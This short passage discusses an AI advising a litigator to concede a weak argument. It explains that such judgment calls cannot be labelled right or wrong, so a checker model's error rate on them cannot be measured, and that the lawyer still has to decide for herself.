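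Suppose the AI advises the litigator to concede a weak argument so that the judge will take the stronger one more seriously. Even if all the cases are real and the memo describes them accurately, whether to follow the advice depends on the judge, the client and how the other side is likely to respond. Nobody can label a few hundred such decisions as right or wrong, so nobody can measure a checker's error rate on them. The litigator can easily ask a second model for objections, but she still has to think the decision through herself.
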